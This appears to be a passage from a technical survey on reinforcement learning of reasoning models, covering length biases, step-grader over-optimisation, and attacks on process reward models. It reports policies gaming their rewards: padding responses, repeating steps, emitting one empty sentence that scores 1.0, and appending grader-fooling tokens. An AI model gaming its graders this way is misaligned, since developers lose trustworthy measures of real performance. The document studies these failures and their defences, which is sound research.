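$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid p)} = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid p, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid p, y_{<t})}$$

The expected value of each term is never negative, so when developers subtract this penalty from the reward, it acts like a small deduction at each step. If the average term is 0.01 and $\beta = 0.1$, the deduction over 1,000 tokens is 1.0, which equals the reward for a correct answer.

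GRPO normally puts the KL penalty in the loss and averages it over the tokens, so the total doesn't grow with length. Fatemi and colleagues still saw the length of the shortest responses collapse in a GRPO run on unsolvable problems, where all advantages were zero and only the KL term was left. They attribute the collapse to that term, but if the code averaged it, a penalty that accumulates with length is unlikely to be the mechanism. Dr. GRPO and DAPO leave the KL penalty out. Yu and colleagues reason that a model learning long chains of thought has to move far from its starting point anyway.

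### Rewards for writing more

Responses can also grow too long when the reward depends only on the answer. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) took two models already trained on another reasoning model's long solutions and trained them further with PPO and a reward of 1 for a right answer. Responses grew until many exceeded the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and accuracy fell, at some points to nearly zero. The loss may have contributed, because the team used OpenRLHF, one of the five code libraries that Liu and colleagues found to divide the loss by response length.

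Yeo and colleagues then made the reward depend on length. Their cosine reward moves smoothly from $r_0$ at length zero to $r_L$ at the maximum length:

$$R(L) = r_L + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_0 - r_L)\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

Right and wrong answers have separate values of $r_0$ and $r_L$, and a response that reaches the length limit gets a fixed penalty. The reward falls with length for right answers, for example from 1 to 0.5, and rises with length for wrong ones, for example from −1 to −0.5. The rise is meant to encourage longer reasoning when the policy is unlikely to succeed.

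This stabilised length and accuracy and improved benchmark results, but the outcome depended on the settings. When longer right answers earned more than shorter ones, length increased sharply. Lowering the reward for right answers relative to wrong ones also lengthened responses, which the team describes as learned risk aversion. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, answering has a positive expected reward when confidence is above 50 per cent, but if a wrong answer earns −9, the threshold rises to 90 per cent.

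With enough training, the policy earned the higher reward for long wrong answers by repeating itself on hard questions instead of trying new approaches. The word "alternatively," which Yeo and colleagues counted as a sign of a change in approach, became rarer. They added a penalty for repeated n-grams (runs of words or tokens), which worked best when applied to the repeated tokens rather than the whole response. The penalty reduced repetition, but Cheng and colleagues' policy later got past a similar check by repeating itself in near-synonyms.

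*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (Chen et al., 2025) also found that models exploited rewards for length. It tested a capped reward for the number of reasoning actions as well.

*Chart-RVR* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2025) trained small vision-language models to answer questions about charts, and its length reward produced an especially crude form of padding. A response earned 1 for the right answer, 1 for the right format and 1 for having between 150 and 400 tokens, along with rewards for reading the chart correctly and for reasoning like a reference solution. Before training, asking the main model to reason first lowered its accuracy on one test set from 82.0 per cent to 41.8 per cent, so there was little incentive for long responses apart from the length reward.

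In some runs the policy padded its responses with blank lines or repeated the same step. These responses still earned the length reward, so training could collapse early and never recover. Sinha and colleagues changed the reward to give 0.5 for a response of 100 tokens and the full amount from 150, so that the policy could lengthen its reasoning gradually. They also gave nothing for responses with more than five line breaks in a row. The line-break rule blocks blank lines but not repeated steps, and a padded response of the right length still earns the same length reward as a reasoned one.

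### Penalties, budgets and targets

DAPO's length penalty applies only near the limit. In the experiments, responses could have up to 20,480 tokens, and the penalty began at 16,384:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le 16{,}384 \\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384 - |y|}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < |y| \le 20{,}480 \\[6pt] -1 & |y| > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a right answer of 18,432 tokens gets 0.5 in total. At the limit, a right answer gets 0, which is still more than any wrong answer gets. The rule has no effect below 16,384 tokens, so it can't stop a 500-token answer from growing to 15,000.

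The length penalty of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, compares the responses to the same problem. If $L_{\text{short}}$ and $L_{\text{long}}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group, then

$$\ell_i = 0.5 - \frac{L_i - L_{\text{short}}}{L_{\text{long}} - L_{\text{short}}}$$

A right answer gets $\ell_i$ added to its usual reward, and a wrong one gets $\min(0, \ell_i)$. A short wrong guess therefore earns no bonus, though it still scores higher than a long failed attempt. The scale is relative, so it can exaggerate trivial differences. If all the responses have between 1,000 and 1,010 tokens, the ten-token gap is worth a full point. Kimi's developers began training without the penalty because it slowed early learning.

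L1, by Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), puts a target length $n^*$ in the prompt. The exact version rewards

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{right}] - \alpha\,|n^* - n|$$

where $n$ is the actual length. This pays for filler whenever the policy finishes early. At $\alpha = 0.0003$, stopping 1,000 tokens short of the target costs 0.3. The other version, L1-Max, treats the target as a budget:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{right}] \times \mathrm{clip}\big(\alpha(n^* - n) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

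Now a correct answer gets a higher reward if it is shorter, and a wrong answer gets no reward at any length, so padding is not rewarded.

Length rewards that sound similar can have opposite effects. *Step-GRPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prints a cosine reward for its baseline that penalises long wrong answers more than short ones, whereas the original cosine reward does the reverse.

| Rule | Right answers | Wrong answers |
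| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO's division by length | Shorter | Longer |
| Cosine reward, Yeo and colleagues | Shorter | Longer |
| Cosine reward, as printed by Li and colleagues | Shorter | Shorter |
| DAPO's penalty | Shorter, above 16,384 tokens | Shorter, above 16,384 tokens |
| Kimi k1.5 | Shorter | Shorter, in the longer half of the group's range |
| L1, exact | Nearest the target | Nearest the target |
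| L1-Max | Shorter, down to a set margin below the budget | No preference |
| Chart-RVR | 150 to 400 tokens | 150 to 400 tokens |

### When a penalty removes needed reasoning

Penalizing long responses can reduce accuracy. In the *DAPO* runs, the GRPO baseline penalized any response that hit the length limit, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point. The first change was to ignore those responses during training, which raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30 to 36 per cent.

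Li and colleagues give accuracy and average token counts for several models with 1.5 billion parameters. L1's developers started from DeepScaleR, which other researchers had trained from the R1 distilled model, so DeepScaleR is the closest comparison:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1 distilled | 28.7%, 11,815 tokens | 71.5%, 7,906 tokens |
| DeepScaleR | 31.4%, 7,310 tokens | 73.6%, 4,643 tokens |
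| L1, exact | 24.4%, 2,855 tokens | 70.5%, 2,280 tokens |
| L1-Max | 27.7%, 2,989 tokens | 73.2%, 2,588 tokens |
| Step-RS2 | 36.7%, 2,779 tokens | 76.5%, 3,146 tokens |

The exact version of L1 used about 60 per cent fewer tokens than DeepScaleR on AIME and scored 7 points lower. On the easier AMC problems, it used half as many tokens and scored 3 points lower. We would expect a larger drop on AIME if short targets removed reasoning that hard problems need, but 7 points on AIME is only about two problems. L1-Max's scores fell less on both benchmarks.

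Li and colleagues' model, Step-RS2, was accurate and gave short responses. Its reward combined answer checks with step scores divided by a factor that grows with the number of steps. So shorter responses aren't always less accurate. However, the AIME result amounts to 11 problems out of 30. The team also limited its own model to 8,000 tokens, and the R1 model's average exceeds that, so the models in the table weren't all tested under the same conditions.

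Several methods try to avoid the loss by penalising length less on hard problems. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) applies a high penalty to simple tasks and a minimal one to complex tasks, and gives wrong answers zero reward at any length. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes this penalty as more lenient on longer responses. The policy could exploit that by writing more, because extra tokens are penalised less once a response is already long. The survey also covers methods that base a token budget on a problem's difficulty, so the policy can't change the budget by writing more.

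### Telling useful length from gaming

The usual warning sign is rising length without rising accuracy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends switching to Dr. GRPO when this happens. Yu and colleagues track length alongside accuracy on held-out problems, because training reward often has little relation to held-out accuracy. They add that length can stall or fall for long periods in a healthy run.

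A rise in both is harder to interpret, because the model may be improving and padding at once. One test is to cut every response at a fixed budget of, say, 4,000 tokens, count unfinished ones as wrong, and measure accuracy, then repeat this for several budgets. If a later checkpoint is better only at large budgets, it is using the extra length to solve more problems. If it is worse at small budgets and no better at large ones, the added text isn't helping. A comparison between models should also count the tokens used, because one average DeepScaleR answer on AIME uses more tokens than two from L1-Max.

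A developer can look for idle text by truncating responses at several points and making the model answer immediately, as SHAPE does to estimate its potential. If accuracy reaches 70 per cent after 2,000 tokens and is still 70 per cent after 6,000, the last 4,000 tokens didn't improve the answers on average. Accuracy can also stay flat at the start or in the middle of a response. A flat stretch isn't proof of padding, because a useful check usually confirms an answer that was already right and improves accuracy only in the few cases where it catches an error. Those cases should produce a small rise in accuracy if the sample is large enough.

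Repetition measures, such as the share of n-grams that have already appeared, take little enough compute to run on every batch, but they miss paraphrase and pointless new material. Counting phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" is even less reliable. Liu and colleagues found such phrases in the output of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, and found that self-reflection in R1-Zero itself wasn't necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

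Comparisons of length between right and wrong answers are common but easy to misread. In figures from Fatemi and colleagues, the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distilled model averaged 3,518 tokens for right answers on MATH-500 and 11,519 for wrong ones. Hard problems lead to both longer answers and more errors, so the gap doesn't show that length causes errors. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 90 per cent of the time in 500 tokens and a hard one 10 per cent of the time in 5,000. Its right answers average 950 tokens and its wrong ones 4,550, even though length doesn't affect accuracy on either problem.

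The same effect can look like length drift. If the model learns to solve the easy problem every time, all its wrong answers come from the hard one, so the average length of its wrong answers rises from 4,550 to 5,000 tokens without any response getting longer. This could explain the 5 per cent rise in *R²PO*. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem, and tracking a fixed set of problems through training, removes most of this confounding.

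The most direct test is to change the suspected cause and train again. Liu and colleagues changed the loss for a Llama model further trained on mathematical text. Under GRPO, accuracy and length rose together, which looked like the model learning to reason at length. Under the modified loss, Dr. GRPO, length grew much less, which suggests that much of the growth came from the original loss.

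## What happens as the policy optimises harder against a flawed step grader

A better rule for combining step scores removes some of the ways a policy can earn reward without solving the problem, but it doesn't correct the grader's mistakes. Long training against a flawed grader therefore tends to end in over-optimisation, where the true reward at first rises with the grader's reward, then levels off and falls while the grader's reward keeps rising.

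*What Broke & Why* describes a run of this kind, in which a search agent earned separate points for searching, citing sources and keeping to the required format. Its reward stayed at about 0.50 while its share of exactly right answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. Doubling the maximum length didn't help, because the agent could still collect those points without answering correctly. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where the reward came from a list of criteria, the true score peaked near training step 240 while the proxy kept rising. The same happened at about step 270 in the PURE run that relied on step scores alone.

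*Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, a diffusion language model trained with scores from a PRM built on Mistral-7B. On MATH problems, the PRM's scores rose steadily while accuracy fell. With responses of 512 tokens, the best checkpoint solved 36.0 per cent of the test problems, against 39.2 per cent for a run without the PRM. Grading was hard because the PRM had learned from complete solutions, and a diffusion model's unfinished text has gaps in it. The PRM often returned no valid number, and the team replaced those scores with zeros.

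### The curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, systematically measured the rise and fall of the true reward. Human judgements cost too much for so many measurements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's labels for pairs of responses. They then optimised policies against the small models and used the large one to measure the true reward. All these models scored whole responses to general instructions, so the results apply to step graders only by analogy.

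Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, and set the starting model's true reward to zero. The formulas that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best of } n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first describes picking the highest-scored of $n$ samples and the second describes reinforcement learning. Each has its own constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

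Take the second formula with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$. Its slope is $1 - 0.4 - 0.4 \log d$, which is zero at $\log d = 1.5$. The true reward therefore peaks at $d = e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, where the policy has gained 1.8. The gain is gone when $\log d = 2.5$, at a $d$ of about 12.2. In terms of KL divergence, the peak is at 20 nats and the gain is gone at 148. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.)

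The gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 times as large whatever the constants. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence in these runs grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the curve held that far, a run that peaked at step 500 would lose its whole gain by about step 1,360.

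Larger reward models made over-optimisation slower. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted reward models of every size, so the improvement came from a lower $\beta$. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 4.5 to 10.3 and raises the gain there from 1.8 to 3.1. More preference data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence.

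The team proposed the best-of-$n$ formula from data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at the start of training, and its inventors say it probably doesn't hold near that point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that this formula also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Correcting those methods for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

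A flawed grader doesn't always produce this curve. If a grader scores every response 0.2 too high, it still ranks them correctly, and training on it does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) lists other patterns that researchers have derived for best-of-$n$ selection, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. The pattern depends on which responses the grader overrates and how likely the policy is to write them.

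### How far a given amount of data can take the policy

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no clean law for the amount of preference data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. Suppose that a developer has $M$ comparisons between responses and allows the policy a KL divergence of at most $K$. If the true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain in true reward is at most

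$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The bound combines two limits. The first comes from the divergence. For any positive $t$, a policy within $K$ of the starting model can gain at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$, and minimising over $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The second comes from the data. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2M$. The largest of $2M$ normal draws averages at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2M)}$.

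A developer should therefore let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Doubling the data justifies raising the budget by only about 0.7 nats. If the peak true reward is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 40 per cent.

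To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained graders with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. They evaluated the graders on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For the smallest grader, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak true reward. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, too close to tell the two apart, but both fit far better than $\sqrt{M}$ (80.3 per cent) or $M$ (57.1 per cent). For the two larger graders, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit best by a statistically significant margin. The fits held even though the true rewards for the prompts they inspected were not normally distributed.

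These tests selected or reweighted responses that the starting model had already written, without training a policy. The law therefore describes how high the peak can be, but it can't be used to predict how soon a PPO or GRPO run will pass it.

### Why errors add up over steps

A grader of whole responses makes one error per response, while a step grader can make one at every step. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and at each step the policy writes whichever of 16 possible continuations has the highest score. All 16 are equally good. Each score is the continuation's true quality plus an error drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the sum of the scores contains

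$$10 \times 0.1 \times 1.77 \approx 1.8$$

of reward that the policy did nothing to earn. If a right answer earns 1, this noise is worth more than being right.

The example assumes that errors are independent, both between continuations and between steps, and that scores have no upper limit. If scores are already close to a cap of 1, the policy has less room to exploit them. Policy gradient training does not compare 16 continuations as the example does, but it has a similar effect because it raises the probability of whatever scored above average. A grader gives the same text the same score each time, so its errors are fixed and the policy can learn them.

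The next table compares adding up the scores with taking the lowest, assuming all steps have the same true quality. The figures are the average difference between the score a response receives and the score a perfect grader would give it.

| Rule | No selection, 10 steps | Selection at each step, 10 steps | Selection at each step, 40 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 0 | +1.77 | +7.1 |
| Minimum | −0.15 | +0.10 | +0.07 |

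Selection adds 1.77 to the sum and 0.25 to the minimum. The unearned part of the sum grows with every step, while the minimum hardly changes. This matters when a developer adds the step scores to an outcome reward of fixed size, because the minimum can't outweigh that reward. Relative to its own size, however, the minimum increases more than the sum. If the true quality is 0.8 at each of ten steps, selection raises the minimum from 0.65 to 0.90, or about 38%, and the sum from 8.0 to 9.8, or about 22%. When step scores are the only reward, GRPO rescales them, so the minimum loses most of the advantage of its smaller absolute increase.

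Choosing among complete solutions exploits much less noise than selecting at every step. The ten errors in a solution partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only 0.32, and the best of 16 complete solutions gains about 0.56. Selecting at every step also moves the policy much further from the starting model, by up to 18.4 nats instead of 1.8. A developer would have to rank about 250 million complete solutions to move it as far. The limit $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ on the gain from moving $K$ nats applies to noise as well as to true reward, and at 18.4 nats it is 1.9. Selecting at every step comes close to this limit, so it exploits noise almost as efficiently as possible.

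Independent errors waste reward, but they don't explain why the true reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton show that if the true quality and the error are independent and normally distributed, the share of any gain in score that is real is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If response quality has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the grader's error has one of 0.1, only a fifth of the gain in the grader's score is real, but true reward still rises. True reward falls only if some of the grader's errors favour worse responses over better ones. Noise in Monte Carlo labels partly averages out over many similar steps, but the bias from accepting any error that the completer can sometimes repair does not.

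### Three step graders under attack

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in three open step graders. They edited solutions by hand-picked rules, searched for text that raises the score, and trained a policy on the scores. The two Skywork-o1-Open-PRM graders, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, estimate the chance of eventual success, so the reward was the last step's score. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is meant to locate the first error, so the reward was the lowest step score. Neither rule adds up the scores, so summing can't explain the failures that follow.

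For the first test, GPT-4o edited solutions from ProcessBench. Some edits changed only the style, and others made the solution wrong or cut its link to the question. The table gives the average change in reward for the two graders with 7 billion parameters:

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
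| Different question, same solution | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption in a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| No question at all | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Style made almost no difference to the graders' scores, whereas the grader in *CoLD* scored longer steps higher. Among the damaging edits, the Qwen grader heavily penalised changed numbers and unfounded assumptions, but removing the question barely affected its scores. Most of the damaging edits had little effect on the Skywork grader's scores.

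Two of these results need some caution. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalised a swapped question and Qwen mostly missed it, but the averages show the opposite. The test with unfounded assumptions is also hard to interpret, because an added assumption may not affect the rest of the solution. In their example, the added remark is that two numbers are both greater than 20, and no later step has to depend on it.

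The second test used the grader's gradients to search for tokens that would raise its scores for eight wrong solutions to AIME 2024 problems. With 100 tokens appended, the average reward from the smallest Skywork grader rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens also raised the scores of eight wrong solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which the search had not used, from 0.31 to 0.92. The tokens were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus".

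The larger graders were much more resistant. On the AIME 2025 solutions, adding 100 tokens raised the 7-billion-parameter Skywork score only from 0.32 to 0.38 and lowered the Qwen score from 0.29 to 0.25. For Qwen, the team put the tokens before the solution because text after the first error can't raise the lowest score. Even on the solutions the search was optimising, the Qwen score ended lower than it started. This suggests that this particular search failed, but it doesn't show that no tokens could raise the score.

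### What the policies learned to write

The third test confirmed that the Qwen grader had a weakness the search had missed. Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using a grader's score as the only reward. They also tracked the share of right answers.

| Grader | Reward | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | From about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Never above 3 to 4% |
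| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 1.0 within 100 training steps | Fell to 0% |

With the Qwen grader, the policy ended up giving every problem the same reply: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This reply contains no errors for the grader to find. Neither did the reply "Thank you." in the PURE experiments, which also used the minimum step reward.

With the Skywork grader, the policy wrote elaborate solutions that were wrong. To find out how much of their score came from style, the team had the solutions reworded without changing the mathematics. If the policy had learned to reason better, the rewording should leave the score alone. The average rewards on AIME 2025 problems were:

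| Solutions | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the reward by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 (43 per cent) of that gain. Since rewording ordinary solutions barely changed the larger Skywork grader's scores, the trained policy had probably learned particular phrasings that the small grader overrated. A test on ordinary text would miss such phrasings if they are rare before training.

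Tiwari and colleagues attribute the other 57 per cent of the reward gain to content rather than style, but this doesn't mean that the reasoning improved. Accuracy stayed close to zero, so much of that 57 per cent may come from exploits that survive rewording, such as introducing more advanced-looking concepts or covering more cases.

The policy in *Reward Under Attack* was small, and its problems were few and very hard. Its accuracy of 3 to 4 per cent is about one of the 30 AIME problems. A policy that solves so few problems gives any grader few good solutions to reward, and its accuracy had little room to fall. Without a matching run trained on checked answers, one can't tell how much accuracy a sound reward would have produced. In the PURE experiments, models with 7 billion parameters improved for more than 200 training steps on step scores alone, on problems that they could often solve.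 *Reward Under Attack* is good evidence that a policy quickly learns exploits when it rarely solves problems correctly, but weaker evidence about what happens when it can solve a fair share of them.

### Which errors mislead and which do not

Whether an error does damage depends on the policy as well as the grader. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out how different errors affect training by policy gradient. In their simplest case, each response $y$ has its own logit $z(y)$, a number inside the model that sets the response's probability. During training it changes at the rate

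$$\frac{dz(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - V\big]$$

where $r(y)$ is the proxy reward and $V$ is the policy's average proxy reward, so the term in brackets is the advantage. Because of the factor $\pi(y)$, a response with a positive advantage gains ground faster if it is already common. The table applies their categories to step graders, with examples added:

| Error | Effect | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
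| A bad response scores above the best one | Misleads the policy | An empty opening sentence gets 1.0 |
| A bad response scores between the average and the best, and is more common than the best | Stalls learning | A vague plan gets 0.8 and a full solution gets 1 |
| A poor response gets the wrong score but stays below the average | Usually harmless | A wrong step gets 0.2 instead of 0 |
| A response that the policy almost never writes gets the wrong score | Harmless for a time | A string of symbols gets 1.0 |
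| A common, mediocre response scores too low | Can speed up learning | A half-finished solution gets 0 |

Suppose a policy writes a full solution 1 per cent of the time, a vague plan 30 per cent of the time and useless text otherwise, and the grader rewards these with 1, 0.8 and −1 respectively. The average reward is −0.44. The full solution's logit rises at 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 and the plan's at 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372, which is 26 times as fast. The policy soon writes almost nothing but plans. The average reward is then close to 0.8, so a full solution beats it by only 0.2 and is too rare to have much effect. If the plan scored −1 instead, only the full solution would beat the average, and its probability would rise from the start.

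Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. Their proof treats one prompt at a time, with exact gradients and a much simpler model than a neural network. They found a similar result in a small experiment that used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting rules at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each rule, and the other gave a full point only for following both. When one rule was much easier at first, the half-points could lead the policy to learn that rule and neglect the other, while the stricter reward taught it both. In other cases, the half-points worked and the stricter reward failed. Partial credit can therefore help or hurt depending on what the policy can already do, and the same is true of step rewards, which are a form of partial credit.

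Grader errors on rare responses may not stay harmless as training continues. The theorem guarantees that they have little effect only if the starting probability of those responses is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time, so the longer the run, the rarer an exploit must be at the start for the guarantee to hold. A response can also change gradually, one step at a time, so the policy can come to produce a text that the starting model would never have written in full.

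Since the damage depends on the policy, a grader's accuracy on a fixed set of examples is a poor guide to how it will perform in training. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and found that the reward models' usual accuracy only weakly predicted how much the policies improved. A revised measure, which ignores mistakes on responses that score below the policy's average, usually did better, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. These reward models scored whole responses, but a step grader's F1 on ProcessBench is also measured on a fixed set of solutions, so there is little reason to expect it to predict training results better.

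### What a KL penalty can limit

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, because the grader has usually been trained on text like that model's. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the penalty made training settle at a smaller KL divergence, much as stopping early would. It didn't change the true reward at a given divergence, but it raised the proxy reward, which widened the gap between the two. They warn that the result may depend on their settings.

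Distance is also a rough measure of danger, because an exploit can be close to the starting model. Moving all of the policy's probability onto a set of responses that the starting model writes a tenth of the time takes log 10, or 2.3 nats. A developer who allowed 20 nats, the distance at which the true reward peaked in the worked example, would also allow the policy to always write a single response that the starting model had a one in 485 million chance of writing. Wahi points out more generally that policies can't be ranked by distance alone for how exposed they are to the grader's flaws, since a policy can also move far in directions where the grader is accurate.

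*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a case in which the measured divergence stayed tiny. A model trained with GRPO on legal questions showed this pattern early in its run:

| Training step | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy on 84 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

The drop from 42 right answers to 28 comes from a small sample, but training also lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points on 320 other questions, while the answers gained citations and legal jargon.

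The logged divergence of 0.0073 probably understates how far the policy had moved. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of $K$ over whole responses can change the probability of any outcome by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, which here is 6 percentage points, much less than the drop in the table. The figure is more likely an average per token, as is common in GRPO code. In that case, a 300-token answer would have a total divergence of about 2.2 nats, which is large enough to allow an exploit. A low logged divergence therefore doesn't rule out an exploit, and developers need to know whether it is measured per token or per response before comparing it with the scaling laws.

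Even the total KL divergence isn't comparable between methods. Reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-$n$ selection for the same gain, so a limit that suits one method is wrong for the other.

### Stopping early and using several graders

If the true reward peaks and then falls, one can stop training at the peak. On the smooth curve with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the timing does not need to be exact, since stopping at half the peak distance keeps 85 per cent of the largest gain and stopping 50 per cent beyond it keeps 89 per cent. But a real run can also collapse suddenly, as PURE did within five updates when its step scores were doubled. Stopping in time then requires saved checkpoints and frequent checks of some measure of true reward, such as accuracy on a set of problems with known answers.

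Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, followed a run well past its peak. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the grade-school problems of GSM8K without using the answers. They gave each solution to an evaluator, which was the same model as the policy, with the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator assigned to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to above 90, almost exactly as it did with checked answers.

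When training continued, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or declaring that it was the only logical conclusion. Stopping when held-out accuracy peaked would have avoided the collapse, but Rentschler and Roberts note that it leaves the evaluator's weakness in place. The developer gives up any further improvement that a better evaluator would allow.

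Another approach is to combine several graders that may make different mistakes. Averaging four graders with independent errors would halve the noise, reducing the unearned reward in the ten-step example from 1.8 to 0.9. But graders trained on similar data from similar base models are likely to share some errors. If half of each grader's error variance were common to all of them, averaging four would reduce the unearned reward only to 1.4, and even an unlimited number would leave 1.25.

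Coste and colleagues argued in 2023 that ensembles of reward models effectively reduce reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested this with human preferences instead of synthetic labels and found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't prevent several exploits that the researchers examined in detail.

Rentschler and Roberts also tried an ensemble, averaging the rewards from the policy itself and three other models (Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo). The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had settled on patterns that most of the evaluators scored highly.

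Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining graders with complementary weaknesses, such as Skywork and Qwen. This could counter the empty opening sentence on AIME problems, because Skywork estimates the chance of success, which is very low there. On easy problems that chance is high, so the graders could both approve the sentence.

Showing the evaluator a few correct answers protected accuracy better than adding three more evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts gave the evaluator the correct answer for 10 per cent of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable. With 1 per cent, it slipped only slightly. The logarithm in the reward may help to explain why so few were enough. Raising the evaluator's probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to nearly 1 increases the reward by about 0.1. If the evaluator has the correct answer and gives a wrong one a 1 in 10,000 probability of "Yes", the reward is −9.2.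 Such a penalty on just 1 per cent of problems lowers the average reward by about 0.09, which nearly cancels the gain from the exploit.

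## Whether a step grader earns its place, and what keeps it accurate

DeepSeek's developers tried process reward models early in their work on R1 and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's report, gives their reasons. They found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. They also wrote that a model-based step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that the grader would need a retraining pipeline. For R1-Zero they used no learned reward models, only rules that checked the answer and the format.

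Later experiments support most of this. Policies split and merged their steps to increase their reward, and graders missed many errors on hard problems. DeepSeek's word "inevitably" is harder to defend, because the PURE runs with a tenth of the answers checked stayed stable to the end. But those runs lasted only a few hundred updates on small models, and DeepSeek was describing much larger-scale training.

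According to Zhang's survey of work up to July 2026, rewards based on the final answer became the norm for reasoning models. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates these outcome rewards as harder to hack than step rewards because they rest on known answers. That advantage depends on having the answers. When Rentschler and Roberts used a learned evaluator to reward whole solutions without known answers, accuracy also collapsed.

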